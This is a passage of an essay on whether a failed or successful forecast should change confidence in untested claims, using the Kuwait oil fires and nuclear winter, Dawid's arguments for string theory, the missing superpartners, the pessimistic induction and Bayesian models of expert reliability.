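Larger studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme figures but still supported the conclusion that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling. Nobody could test that conclusion directly. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait began setting fire to its oil wells.

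### What the forecasters expected in Kuwait

On 22 January, the day the first wells burned, Sagan appeared on the television programme *Nightline*. The science magazine *Discover* (1992) later reconstructed his and others' predictions. Sagan compared the likely effects to those of Indonesia's 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused a "year without a summer" and widespread crop failures. He expected serious harm to South Asia and perhaps to much of the Northern Hemisphere.

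Turco's calculation was less dramatic. He scaled down the nuclear winter estimates of the amount of smoke and its self-lofting, and found that a significant amount might reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. Rain would eventually remove it, but some people expected the fires to burn for as long as three years, and fresh smoke would replace what the rain removed. The Middle East might cool by an average of 5°F (about 3°C), while the smoke over the rest of the hemisphere would be too thin to notice.

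The danger to Asia was a failed monsoon. Each summer the Tibetan plateau heats up, the air above it rises, and moist air flows in from the ocean, bringing rain. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the rains might stop, and hundreds of millions of people would have nothing to harvest.

Other forecasters disagreed from the start. Richard Small of Pacific-Sierra Research, a Californian think tank, assumed less smoke and predicted that most of it would rise only 2 miles (3 km). British and German teams with more complex simulations expected local cooling and a normal monsoon. The Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires* reports that some people predicted warming from the burning oil's carbon dioxide, and that many meteorologists found the gloomier forecasts close to preposterous.

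### What happened

The British and German teams' predictions came closest. Most of the smoke stayed below 2 miles, and some reached 4 miles (6 km), far short of the stratosphere. Kuwait was at times 20°F (11°C) colder than normal, and Bahrain, 150 miles away, had its coldest May on record. The monsoon did not disappear. When specialists met after six months to assess the damage, they found that the world's climate had not become noticeably colder or warmer.

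The check was a clear test of the threat to the monsoon, but a much less clear test of small effects over the whole hemisphere. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted that June and put its own haze into the stratosphere, and an El Niño, a periodic warming of the climate, began soon after. These larger disturbances could have hidden a slight cooling from the oil smoke. Thomas Sullivan, of Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, later ran a simulation in which the smoke drifted over parts of India that had heavy rain, and over Bangladesh just as a cyclone hit. He wondered whether the smoke had *added* to the rain there, but the simulation was his only evidence.

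Discover concluded that everyone had been wrong in one way or another. That is fair about the details, but some were much more wrong than others. The monsoon forecast failed, while rival forecasts predicted roughly what happened. Unlike Newton's theory in the moon example, Turco's account of how the smoke would behave had competitors that the result did not undermine.

### Which of the failed premises does nuclear winter need?

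Four things about the smoke and the fires differed from what the gloomier forecasters had assumed.

The fires went out sooner than Turco's forecast assumed. Firefighters put out the last of about 650 on 6 November 1991, less than ten months after the first was lit. The forecast needed long fires to keep supplying new smoke. In the nuclear winter theory, smoke lasts because it rises above the rain, so this mistake gives no reason to doubt that theory. The mistake is also a poor explanation for the failed monsoon forecast, because wells were still burning when the monsoon arrived in the summer of 1991.

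The smoke was paler than expected. At some wells it was white, possibly because it contained water vapour or salt, and the soot was about half as dark as forecasters had assumed. Paler smoke absorbs less sunlight, so it lofts itself less. Nuclear winter does need dark smoke, but the paleness may have been peculiar to oil wells, and cities burn very different materials. If so, the assumption about the smoke's colour corresponds to H in the arithmetic above. Finding that H was false explains some of the failure without any fault in the theory of self-lofting, and so restores some confidence in that theory.

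The assumption about how high smoke rises is harder to judge. Nuclear winter requires smoke in the stratosphere, and the smoke in Kuwait stayed far below it. However, the theory relies on the updrafts of firestorms that cover whole districts of a city, while Kuwait had hundreds of separate well fires. Someone could therefore accept that oil smoke stays low and still expect firestorm smoke to rise high, but could no longer assume that smoke released at low altitude will reliably lift itself to the stratosphere.

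The behaviour of the soot in water is the most damaging of the four. Particles that should have repelled water mixed with it. Randy Cofer of NASA explained that even when a particle is 99% one compound, the other 1% can determine how it behaves in water if it is on the surface. Nobody yet knew why this was happening in Kuwait, but it probably made the smoke wash out of the air faster than forecasters had expected. The untested claim that 75 to 90 percent of the smoke from a nuclear war would escape the rain was also based on the assumption that soot repels water, which the Kuwait observations contradicted.

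Even so, how far this carries over depends on where the smoke starts, because rain can only remove soot from the air it falls through. The way soot behaves in water matters a great deal if the smoke spends days or weeks lower down before reaching the stratosphere, but hardly at all if a firestorm sends most of its smoke there directly.

### The critics and Turco's reply

Critics of nuclear winter used the failure as evidence against the theory. In an article published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, a scientist who had debated Sagan on *Nightline* calls the theory "politics disguised as science". The author argues that it required a smoke layer of just the right thickness to cover the whole Earth for months, and notes that the smoke from Kuwait rained out after a few days. The article opens by likening the old fear of nuclear winter to the present fear of global warming.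 The author thus extends doubt about the effects of oil smoke to those of nuclear war, and then to climate change, without giving an argument for either step.

Turco answered that "comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant", because the Kuwait fires produced less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would produce. He is right about the difference in size. A hundredth of the smoke might well not harm the global climate even if the full amount would be disastrous, and for that reason alone the absence of a global catastrophe in 1991 is weak evidence against nuclear winter.

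But Turco had made his Kuwait forecast by scaling down the nuclear winter estimates, and a difference in scale does not excuse an error in how much soot the rain removes. Some of those estimates came from small experimental fires. Discover reported that several researchers already wanted to overhaul the figures for smoke production and self-lofting, though they expected the basic theory to survive. Small called the burning oil fields a "giant laboratory for the future", and if they were, their results are relevant to the nuclear winter estimates.

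"Nuclear winter" covers claims of different strengths, and Kuwait does not affect them equally. The claim that a thick layer of soot in the stratosphere would cool the ground came through almost untouched, since no such layer formed. Claims about how much soot a given war would put there deserved a real cut. If rain removed 60% of the smoke instead of 20%, for example, the amount left to rise would be half as large. (Whether people should also have trusted Sagan less is a separate matter.)

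### Smoke from the Second World War

Old records offered another possible check. Bombing had burned dozens of cities by 1945, so if city smoke cools the planet, measurements from the time might show the cooling. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who had worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, looked for it with Brian Zambri in 2018.

Robock and Zambri, in *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?*, start from the 461 km² that American bombers burned in 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945. Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5% of the smoke. To estimate the soot that reached the stratosphere, they multiply five quantities:

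soot = area × fuel per unit area × share emitted as soot × share not rained out × share lofted into the stratosphere

The published estimate is about 0.5 million tonnes of soot, a figure described as "extremely uncertain", with an expected cooling of 0.1 to 0.2°C. The uncertainty may be even greater, because the printed inputs give a total a hundred times smaller. At 1.6 kg of fuel per square metre, the 461 km² that burned held only about 0.74 million tonnes of fuel. If 1.6% of that was emitted as soot, 80% of the soot was not rained out and 50% of the remainder was lofted, the total is about 0.005 million tonnes. Either the printed fuel figure or the published total must therefore be wrong. If the smaller total is right, there was almost no cooling to detect.

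The estimate that 80% of the soot escapes the rain comes from a 2007 study by Owen Toon, Turco and others. It is within the range that researchers assumed in the 1980s, before the soot in Kuwait turned out to mix with water.

Robock and Zambri looked for two signs of smoke: weaker sunlight and lower temperatures. Mountaintop observatories in Chile and California recorded slightly weaker sunlight in 1944 and 1945, about 3 watts per square metre below the 1940–1943 average. Ordinary pollution might explain the dip in 1944, but the sunlight weakened further in 1945 even though industrial output fell. Robock and Zambri think soot in the stratosphere may have been the reason. Temperatures over land fell by about 0.1°C in 1945, though 1945 and 1946 were not significantly colder than the early 1940s. Sea temperature records could not reliably show a cooling this small. During the war, sailors avoided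 showing lights on deck at night, so they carried their buckets of seawater indoors before measuring the temperature, which warmed the water. Ships changed their method after the war, and this created a false drop of about 0.3°C in the records, larger than the effect Robock and Zambri were looking for.

They concluded that the record is consistent with the expected cooling but that nobody can formally detect it. They add, correctly, that this does not invalidate nuclear winter theory, but it doesn't support the theory much either. Suppose a clear signal had a 15% chance of appearing if the theory is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. Finding no clear signal would then lower confidence in the theory from 70% to about 68%.

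### The Canadian smoke plume of 2017

Wildfires in western Canada provided a much better check. On 12 August 2017, they created a thunderstorm that carried about 300,000 tonnes of smoke to a height of 12 km, and satellites followed the smoke for eight months. In *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume* (2019), Yu, Toon and colleagues compared these observations with a climate model.

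The smoke rose from 12 to 23 km within two months. In the model, it rose because sunlight heated the black carbon, the dark part of the soot. When the researchers switched that heating off, the smoke drifted towards the poles and sank out of the stratosphere. The height also depended on how much black carbon the smoke contained. The model plume reached only 18 km with 1% black carbon and 25 km with 5%, and 2% gave the best match. The researchers chose 2% to fit the plume, so the match alone would be modest evidence, but measurements of smoke from a Californian fire in 2013 had found a similar share.

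Scientists had predicted self-lofting since the 1980s. In *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), a news release from the University of Colorado, Toon says that this was the first time anyone had observed it. The wildfire smoke contained about 6,000 tonnes of black carbon, while nuclear winter studies typically use about 50,000 tonnes for each weapon that hits a city. So self-lofting works with much less soot than those studies use.

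The Canadian smoke should raise confidence in self-lofting by more than Kuwait lowered it. In Kuwait, the pale smoke and the rain could also explain why the plumes stayed low, whereas in Canada the model could not reproduce the plume's path without solar heating. But the Canadian smoke started at 12 km, already at the edge of the stratosphere, so its later rise provides little evidence about how much soot the rain would remove on the way up from a burning city, which was the assumption that Kuwait had put in doubt. The smoke also stayed far below the 50 km or more that models predict for the darker smoke of burning cities.

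The plume's smoke also had a lifetime of about 150 days in the stratosphere, compared with about 250 in the standard model, which allowed only for winds and mixing. Yu and colleagues attributed the difference to sunlight-driven chemical reactions that destroy the organic part of smoke. Toon said that the cooling in a nuclear winter might therefore be somewhat shorter than models had predicted.

That point is easy to overstate, because the reactions do not directly destroy black carbon, which does most of the heating. The organic material broke down faster than the standard model allowed, but it still lasted longer than assumed in most nuclear winter studies, which left it out on the grounds that it would vanish quickly. The 2017 plume supported one premise of the theory and showed that another needed correcting.

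Robock drew a stronger conclusion, saying in Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* that the study supports earlier findings that even a small nuclear war would have dire effects on the climate. The study supports one step in that argument, but the findings also depend on how much of a city burns and how sooty the smoke is, and a forest fire provides little evidence about either.

### What is still uncertain

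*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) is an independent review that the US Congress requested in 2021. The committee did no modelling of its own. It listed what scientists do not know at each stage, from the use of the weapons to the effects on society.

According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if a lot of soot reached the upper troposphere and stratosphere, but they disagree about whether it would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect that it would, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests help to explain the split. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle how much soot would rise.

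The committee also treats the number of weapons as an open question. Many earlier studies assumed that countries would fire tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than they now have. Some assumed that a country would use its entire arsenal, although it is more likely to use about half. The committee suggests four scenarios for future models, ranging from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads.

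The National Academies find the greatest uncertainty among the physical stages in the fires and their emissions. Researchers know less about the fuel in cities than in forests. Past fires may be poor guides because building materials and fire safety have changed, which is another reason not to rely on the records from 1945. Nobody knows how well rubble would burn compared with standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do after a nuclear attack.

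Further along the chain, fire models often cannot predict whether smoke will stop in the troposphere, where it lasts for days or weeks, or reach the stratosphere, where it can last for years. The ratio of black carbon to organic material in city smoke is also highly uncertain, and it affects how far the smoke rises, how long it stays aloft and how much it cools the ground. The removal of soot by rain "remains a major unknown", partly because scientists do not know how organic coatings change the way soot particles take up water. More than thirty years earlier, Cofer had raised much the same question about the smoke over Kuwait.

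## Can a field's record with tested theories tell us about its untested ones?

Nuclear winter and the Kuwait forecast shared identifiable premises, such as the claim that soot repels water. Often two claims share only the kind of specialist who made them and the kind of reasoning behind them. In one such case, physicists and philosophers have argued for years about whether the successes of particle physics are a reason to trust string theory, which nobody can yet test.

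### Dawid's meta-inductive argument

String theory treats the basic constituents of matter as tiny strings, and it is the most widely studied attempt to describe gravity together with the other forces. Its characteristic effects should appear only at energies far beyond what any collider can reach. Many physicists who work on it have trusted it for decades anyway, and the philosopher of science Richard Dawid investigated whether that trust could be reasonable.

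In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) describes three observations that might support an untested theory. Scientists may have searched hard for alternatives and found none. The theory may explain things that nobody designed it to explain. Other theories in the field that met the same conditions may have usually held up when tested. Dawid calls reasoning from the third observation the *meta-inductive argument*, because it generalises over theories instead of events. A common example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Physicists trusted it for decades before they found the Higgs boson in 2012, largely because they knew of no other workable explanation.

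Dawid doesn't think any of these observations is enough alone. Physicists may have found no alternatives because they weren't clever enough, and past successes are weak evidence for a new theory that may differ in kind from the earlier ones. But the observations can support each other. If there were many possible theories and physicists had missed most of them, they would usually have picked a wrong one, and experiments would have shown that. A good record therefore suggests that few theories fit the data.

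### What a failed search for alternatives proves

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove part of this. T is the claim that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F is the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative without finding one. F bears on T indirectly, through the number of alternatives that exist, which nobody knows. It can't bear on T directly because a theory such as string theory makes no predictions about how physicists' searches will go.

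The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The number of alternatives screens off F from T. For someone who knew how many there were, the failed search would add nothing.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make it more likely that scientists already have the right theory.
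5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger number makes both a failed search and T strictly less likely.

Write yᵢ for the probability that there are exactly i alternatives, tᵢ for the probability of T in that case, and fᵢ for the probability of a failed search, averaged over how difficult the problem might be. The result then simplifies to

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum of yᵢ × yₖ × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢ − fₖ) over all pairs with i smaller than k

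The third and fourth assumptions ensure that neither bracket is ever negative, and the fifth makes at least one term positive, so the failed search raises the probability of T. This is the product formula again, with the number of alternatives in place of a shared assumption. The proof also works for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, showed that the proof doesn't need the second assumption.

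The proof shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose a theory has either no rivals or many, with a 0.9 chance of being right if there are none and 0.1 if there are many. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are many rivals, scientists miss them all with probability 0.1 on an easy problem and 0.9 on a hard one. The table shows the effect of a failed search for three different priors.

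| Prior that there are no rivals | Theory right, before the search | Theory right, after it fails | Problem hard, after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In the first two rows, the search mostly shows that the problem is hard. Dawid and colleagues admit this weakness and suggest basing the prior on the field's record. If similar theories have passed their tests, physicists can estimate how many rivals those theories had and start from that estimate. They would therefore use the record to choose the right row. Tushar Menon objected that the support for string theory might still be negligible. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend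 heavily on the field's past success.

If a field's successes with tested theories count in favor of its untested ones, its failures must count against them. Dawid accepts this in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the magazine Inference, where he wrote that when experiments refute a theory, they also reduce trust in the method that had recommended it.

### The missing superpartners

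Supersymmetry offers a check of that kind. The theory predicts that every known type of particle has a *superpartner* whose spin (a basic property of particles) differs by half a unit. Superpartners must be heavier than the known particles, or physicists would have seen them long ago, but the theory doesn't fix how much heavier. According to *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry – really?* (2025), many physicists expected masses of around 1 TeV (about a thousand times the mass of a proton) or less. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could reach that range.

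Physicists had reasons to expect superpartners, which would help explain why the Higgs boson is so light, and the lightest of which could make up dark matter. Superpartners would also make the strengths of three of the four forces almost equal at very high energies, as physicists would expect if the three were originally one. A theory that began as abstract mathematics had turned out to explain several unrelated facts, the kind of success Dawid's second observation describes.

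Experiments have found no superpartners. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, put the limits at roughly 0.5 TeV for superpartners that feel only the weaker forces and 3 TeV for those that feel the strong force. They calculated how much confidence three imaginary physicists should have lost in "low energy" supersymmetry, the kind with superpartners not too far above the LHC's range.

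| | Before the LHC | After |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 69% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 22% | 19% |

These falls are surprisingly small, partly because the LHC also measured the mass of the Higgs boson. Supersymmetry had required a light Higgs, and Dawid and Wells give a mass in the observed range a probability of 0.9 if supersymmetry is right, against 0.3 on the standard theory of particle physics. They give the absence of superpartners a probability of 0.5 if supersymmetry is right and 1 if it is wrong. Multiplying gives 0.45 for supersymmetry and 0.3 for the standard theory, so on these numbers the two LHC results together slightly favour supersymmetry. Its probability falls mainly because it does worse against theories that unify the forces without it, and because the surviving versions no longer explain why the Higgs boson is light.

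The result depends heavily on the 0.5, which Dawid and Wells chose because they gave half the prior probability to versions in which many of the superpartners are too heavy for the LHC. Someone who had been 90% confident that the LHC would find superpartners if the theory was right should use 0.1 instead, which lowers the neutral physicist's 54% to 19%. Many physicists had talked as if they were that confident, and they can't now adopt 0.5 without admitting that they had overstated their expectations.

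### What this means for string theory

String theory implies supersymmetry, but apparently not at any particular energy. The missing superpartners could therefore count against string theory both because it led people to expect them and because it shares reasoning with supersymmetry.

*Considerations on Quantum Gravity Phenomenology* (2021) accepts that the LHC's failure to find superpartners hasn't refuted string theory, but treats it as strong evidence against the theory because a discovery would have been evidence for it. The failure should lower confidence in string theory, but how much depends on how strongly the theory predicted superpartners that the LHC could find. Suppose two people give string theory a 50% chance of being right, and both think there was a 20% chance of such superpartners existing if it is wrong. If the first person thought the chance was 40% if string theory is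 right, the empty search lowers their confidence in the theory to 43%. If the second thought it was 90%, their confidence falls to 11%.

String theorists have at times sounded like the second person. In 1991, *Superstring Compactification and Target Space Duality* held that string theory, as then understood, required supersymmetry at roughly the energies colliders would reach. By 2012, *The string landscape and low energy supersymmetry* called it almost a truism that string theory made no definite predictions for the LHC, and suggested that supersymmetry might appear only at 30 to 100 TeV. This shift had begun years before the LHC started, though it can look like a retreat from bad news. In 2001, *String Theory, Large Dimensions and Supersymmetry* was already asking what it would mean for string theory to predict low-energy supersymmetry. Physicists who had changed their minds by then had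 less reason to revise their views when the LHC found no supersymmetry.

The second route concerns the method. Joshua Nowry argues in a 2024 master's thesis at York University in Toronto that the missing superpartners undermine Dawid's meta-inductive argument. Supersymmetry, which predicted them, seems to be a clear case of a theory that did well on non-empirical grounds and then fell short in experiments. Nowry adds that Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, would have had an equally good case before physicists abandoned it.

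Supersymmetry never had a proper "no alternatives" argument behind it, since physicists knew of other candidates for dark matter and other ways to get a light Higgs boson. But a defender who excludes the theory on those grounds *after* it disappointed makes the record look better than it is. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid still holds that the arguments for string theory look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. That is hard to reconcile with his own view that failures reduce trust in the method, unless supersymmetry falls outside the record or its failure was very small.

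### Ellis and Silk's objections

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk (2014) reject the whole approach and accuse Dawid of changing the standard of evidence by letting theoretical discoveries stand in for observations. They argue that nobody can know a theory has no alternatives, because people may not have thought of them yet. If experiments don't find superpartners, supporters can always say that the particles are heavier. Ellis and Silk also list elegant ideas that turned out to be wrong, from Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices to SU(5), an early theory that unified three of the forces.

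Dawid has answered the first two points. He uses "confirmation" to mean an increase in probability, and agrees that only experiments can settle whether a theory is right. But he points out that experiments also rely on judgements about whether any alternatives have been missed. In the late 1990s, two groups found a pattern in the light of distant exploding stars that suggested the universe's expansion was speeding up. The data were clear, but physicists spent several years ruling out other explanations before most accepted that one. They had to judge that no good explanation was still missing, and they could trust that judgement because similar ones had proved right before.

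This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban such reasoning altogether, but a weaker defence of string theory in particular. For the stars, physicists were looking for other explanations of a specific set of measurements, while string theorists have to imagine every possible theory of gravity and matter. Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), adds that any theory has no alternatives if you make suitable assumptions, and that string theory does have alternatives.

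The list of elegant failures is also a record, but such records are hard to interpret, as SU(5) shows. The theory implied that protons eventually decay, and physicists were confident that a large detector would observe this. In 1983 they announced that it hadn't. According to Dawid and Wells, theorists had greatly underestimated the uncertainty in their calculations. Measurements in the early 1990s then suggested that, in theories with supersymmetry, the forces unify at an energy at least a hundred times higher. A proton's expected lifetime grows with the fourth power of that energy, so a hundredfold increase makes it a hundred million times longer, and the failure to observe decays was no longer a problem. The field has been overconfident at least twice about how soon an effect would appear. That is a good reason to distrust its next forecast of what a new machine will find, but weaker evidence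 that its underlying theories are wrong.

Ellis and Dawid came closest to agreement over the *multiverse*, the idea that many universes exist besides ours. Dawid expects that physicists will eventually be able to test string theory and find out whether the method was right about it. They can never do that for universes nobody can observe. A record built entirely from testable claims can't show that the method also works for claims that are untestable in principle. Dawid left open whether anyone should use the method for such claims, and Ellis replied "Precisely so" to his statement of the problem.

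### From past failures to present doubt

Philosophers of science have long used the record of science to argue for the opposite conclusion. Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that don't. Caloric theory, for example, described heat as a fluid that turned out not to exist. If six out of seven successful past theories were false, today's are probably false too, an argument known as the *pessimistic induction*. Kyle Stanford's version, in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, so there are probably good alternatives to today's theories that nobody has thought of. Dawid and Stanford thus draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of record about how many alternatives scientists tend to miss.

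Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, replied that Laudan's count leaves out how common true theories were to begin with. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the mistake with a medical test. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and that the test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Although the test is good, only one of the roughly 51 people in 1,000 who test positive will be ill, because the disease is rare.

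Success could be an equally good test of truth for past and current theories, even if most successful past theories were false. Suppose there were 1,210 past theories, and all 10 of the true ones succeeded, along with 5% of the 1,200 false ones. That makes 60 successful false theories, or six for every true one, which is the ratio Laudan gives. Now suppose scientists have improved, and half of 200 current theories are true. With the same success rates, 100 true theories and 5 false ones would succeed, so a successful theory would have about a 95% chance of being true.

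Nobody knows whether science has improved that much, but we can't conclude from Laudan's ratio alone that it hasn't. Magnus and Callender compare that inference to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and then drawing only from the second. Even a random draw tells you about the first urn only if the two have the same mix. They raise the same objection to the opposing argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. Theories enter textbooks because they succeeded, so a sample of textbook theories can't show how often false theories also succeed. Dawid's argument faces this objection too, since a list of famous successes such as the Higgs boson leaves out the theories that physicists have forgotten.

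Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, defends Laudan by questioning whether the base rate exists. Calculating it would mean counting every theory that was both false and unsuccessful, and it is unclear whether that covers the proposals of eminent scientists, everything in the journals or something else. Saatsi also reads Laudan more modestly, as showing only that success isn't a reliable sign of truth. But the medical example puts that claim in doubt, and Laudan's six-to-one ratio can't establish it if nobody can define the base rate. Magnus and Callender would rather judge each theory on its own evidence. That is good advice where such evidence exists, but people usually turn to a field's record because they lack it.

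### When a record carries over

A field's record with tested theories tells us about an untested one only if some cause of the past successes or failures also applies to the untested theory. For Dawid, that cause is a shortage of possible theories. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) says it is awkward to put general relativity and the standard theory of particle physics in the same class as string theory. Dawid shares some of this worry, because string theory is so much harder that physicists may be worse at judging what the alternatives are. More generally, people test the claims that are within reach, and if those are also easier to get right, a good record will make the field look more reliable on its untested claims than it is.

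The record also has to include forgotten theories, and whoever compiles it should decide which theories belong before looking at how they fared. Otherwise a supporter of the field can improve its record by leaving out supersymmetry, and a critic can worsen it by adding the aether.

Even a complete count of failures can mislead if they all come from one part of the field. Saatsi recounts an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which a company's ten-member board has had 240 changes in membership over ten years. All of those changes may have been in one seat, while the other nine members stayed throughout, so a new member can't conclude from the total that most of the board will be gone within a year.

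A field's record of wrong theories makes its next theory less likely to be right. Risk estimates can be too low as well as too high, so a record of wrong estimates is a reason to lower the next one only if most of them were too high.

Thorstad's argument from asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war is a small pessimistic induction of this kind. The cases all point the same way, but astronomers tracking asteroids and climate scientists modelling smoke use very different methods. It is therefore much less clear that their results had a common cause, or that the same cause affects the estimates for the remaining risks.

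## When does an author's error count against the author's other claims?

When one person has made both the tested and the untested claim, confidence in both may rest on the assumption that this person is a good judge of such questions. An error in the tested claim makes that assumption less likely to be true.

### What one error costs

Suppose people who write about risk are either reliable, and wrong on 10% of their claims, or unreliable, and wrong on 60%. A reader gives an unfamiliar author a 0.7 chance of being reliable. If the reader judges one of the author's claims without looking at the argument for it, the probability that it is true is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

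If another of the author's claims fails a check, the odds that the author is reliable fall to a sixth of what they were, because an unreliable author was six times as likely to make that error. If the author's next three claims pass, each one multiplies the odds by 2.25, because a claim has a 0.9 chance of passing if the author is reliable and a 0.4 chance if not.

| What the reader has learned | Chance that the author is reliable | Confidence in the untested claim |
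|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| One error | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| One error and three successes | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The product formula gives the same fall. The untested claim is 0.5 more probable if the author is reliable than if not, and the error lowers the probability that the author is reliable by 0.42, so confidence in the claim falls by 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21.

Three successes outweigh one error, regardless of their order. A reader who hears only about the error arrives at 0.54, although the full record supports 0.81.

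The calculation treats each result as a separate test of the author. If two forecasts failed because both relied on the same false premise, the second failure adds very little evidence about the author. The calculation also assumes that all the claims are of one kind. A misjudged eruption is a reason to doubt a volcanologist's other eruption forecasts, but hardly any reason to doubt the same person's claims about tax law.

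### How a novice can judge an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how someone with no expertise can choose between two experts who disagree. He divided experts' statements into *esoteric* ones, which outsiders can't check, and *exoteric* ones, which they can. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens.

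Outsiders can therefore collect the predictions that have become checkable and see how often each expert was right. A good record suggests that the expert knows things others don't, which is a reason to trust the expert's remaining esoteric statements. This is the same inference as in the table.

Goldman's method works best when every statement will eventually become checkable, because the sample then resembles the rest. With claims about human extinction, a novice can only check the same author's nearer and smaller predictions, and has to hope that skill at those carries over. (Group studies of forecasters have tried to measure whether it does.)

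Goldman also considered whether an expert gains credibility when many others agree. If the others would have agreed whatever the expert said, as a guru's followers might, their agreement adds nothing. It counts only to the extent that they were more likely to agree if the claim was true than if it was false.

### Unreliable witnesses

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a witness whose reliability is uncertain, taking into account how plausible the witness's statement was to begin with. In the basic version, a reliable witness always tells the truth, while an unreliable one makes the statement with some fixed probability, whether or not it is true.

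Hearing something surprising from a fairly trustworthy person is a reason to believe it more and to trust the person less. Suppose a witness has a 0.7 chance of being reliable and reports something that had a probability of 0.1. An unreliable witness would report it half the time, so the probability of the report was 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.22. The chance that the witness is reliable falls from 0.7 to 0.07 / 0.22, or 0.32, while the probability that the statement is true rises from 0.1 to 0.39.

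A reader who finds an extreme claim about risk implausible can reasonably think less of its author, but can't use that lower opinion as a further reason to reject the claim, because the 0.39 already includes it.

Now suppose the witness makes two unrelated statements and one proves false. In this model a reliable witness never says anything false, so the witness must be unreliable, and the other statement goes back to the probability it had before anyone spoke. This is a precise form of the old legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). Even here, we should only ignore the other statement, because the witness has given us no reason to think it false.

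Courts have weakened the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court applied it to witnesses who misstate a fact they could hardly be mistaken about, such as their country of birth, because they are probably lying. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore later called the maxim worthless. He thought its strong forms were untrue to life and its weaker form only told jurors that they might disbelieve a witness, which they could do anyway. India's Supreme Court treats it as a rule of caution with no binding force. In *United States v. Edwards* (2009), the American judge Richard Posner pointed out that witnesses constantly fumble, misspeak and exaggerate, and that few trials would finish if every slip discredited the rest of a witness's testimony.

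The distinction between lies and mistakes also matters outside court. A lie shows that someone is willing to deceive, which could affect anything they say, while an honest mistake is evidence about their judgement on one kind of question. Most failed risk forecasts are honest mistakes, so the 10% error rate for reliable authors is much closer to the truth than the 0% the maxim requires.

### When the argument replaces its author

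In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains what changes when a reader can examine an argument instead of taking a claim on trust. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. Someone who hears only the statements should believe the geologist far more readily. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, the references check out, and the listener knows enough to follow them, the geologist has at best a small advantage.

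If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts who see that evidence come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that evidence exists. Someone who already has all the evidence can judge the argument directly, so the expert's belief gives them no further reason to accept the claim.

If an expert got an earlier proof wrong, that may be a reason to check their next proof more carefully. But once a reader has checked every step, the earlier error is no reason to doubt the new proof.

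Few arguments about risk are like proofs, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons why authority still matters. Good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that a reader can't find in the argument itself. Judging whether one step supports the next may also take an intuition that comes only from decades of work. In the first comment, the economist Robin Hanson added that people seldom publish full technical cases, and that the arguments they do present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually rely too much on authority when they could partly assess the arguments themselves.

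Partial assessment is also risky because it may miss a single flaw that ruins the argument. A reader who answered the essay seventeen years later observed that popular cranks win debates because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. Goldman had suggested that a novice could at least notice which expert answers objections better, but a fluent crank may pass that test.

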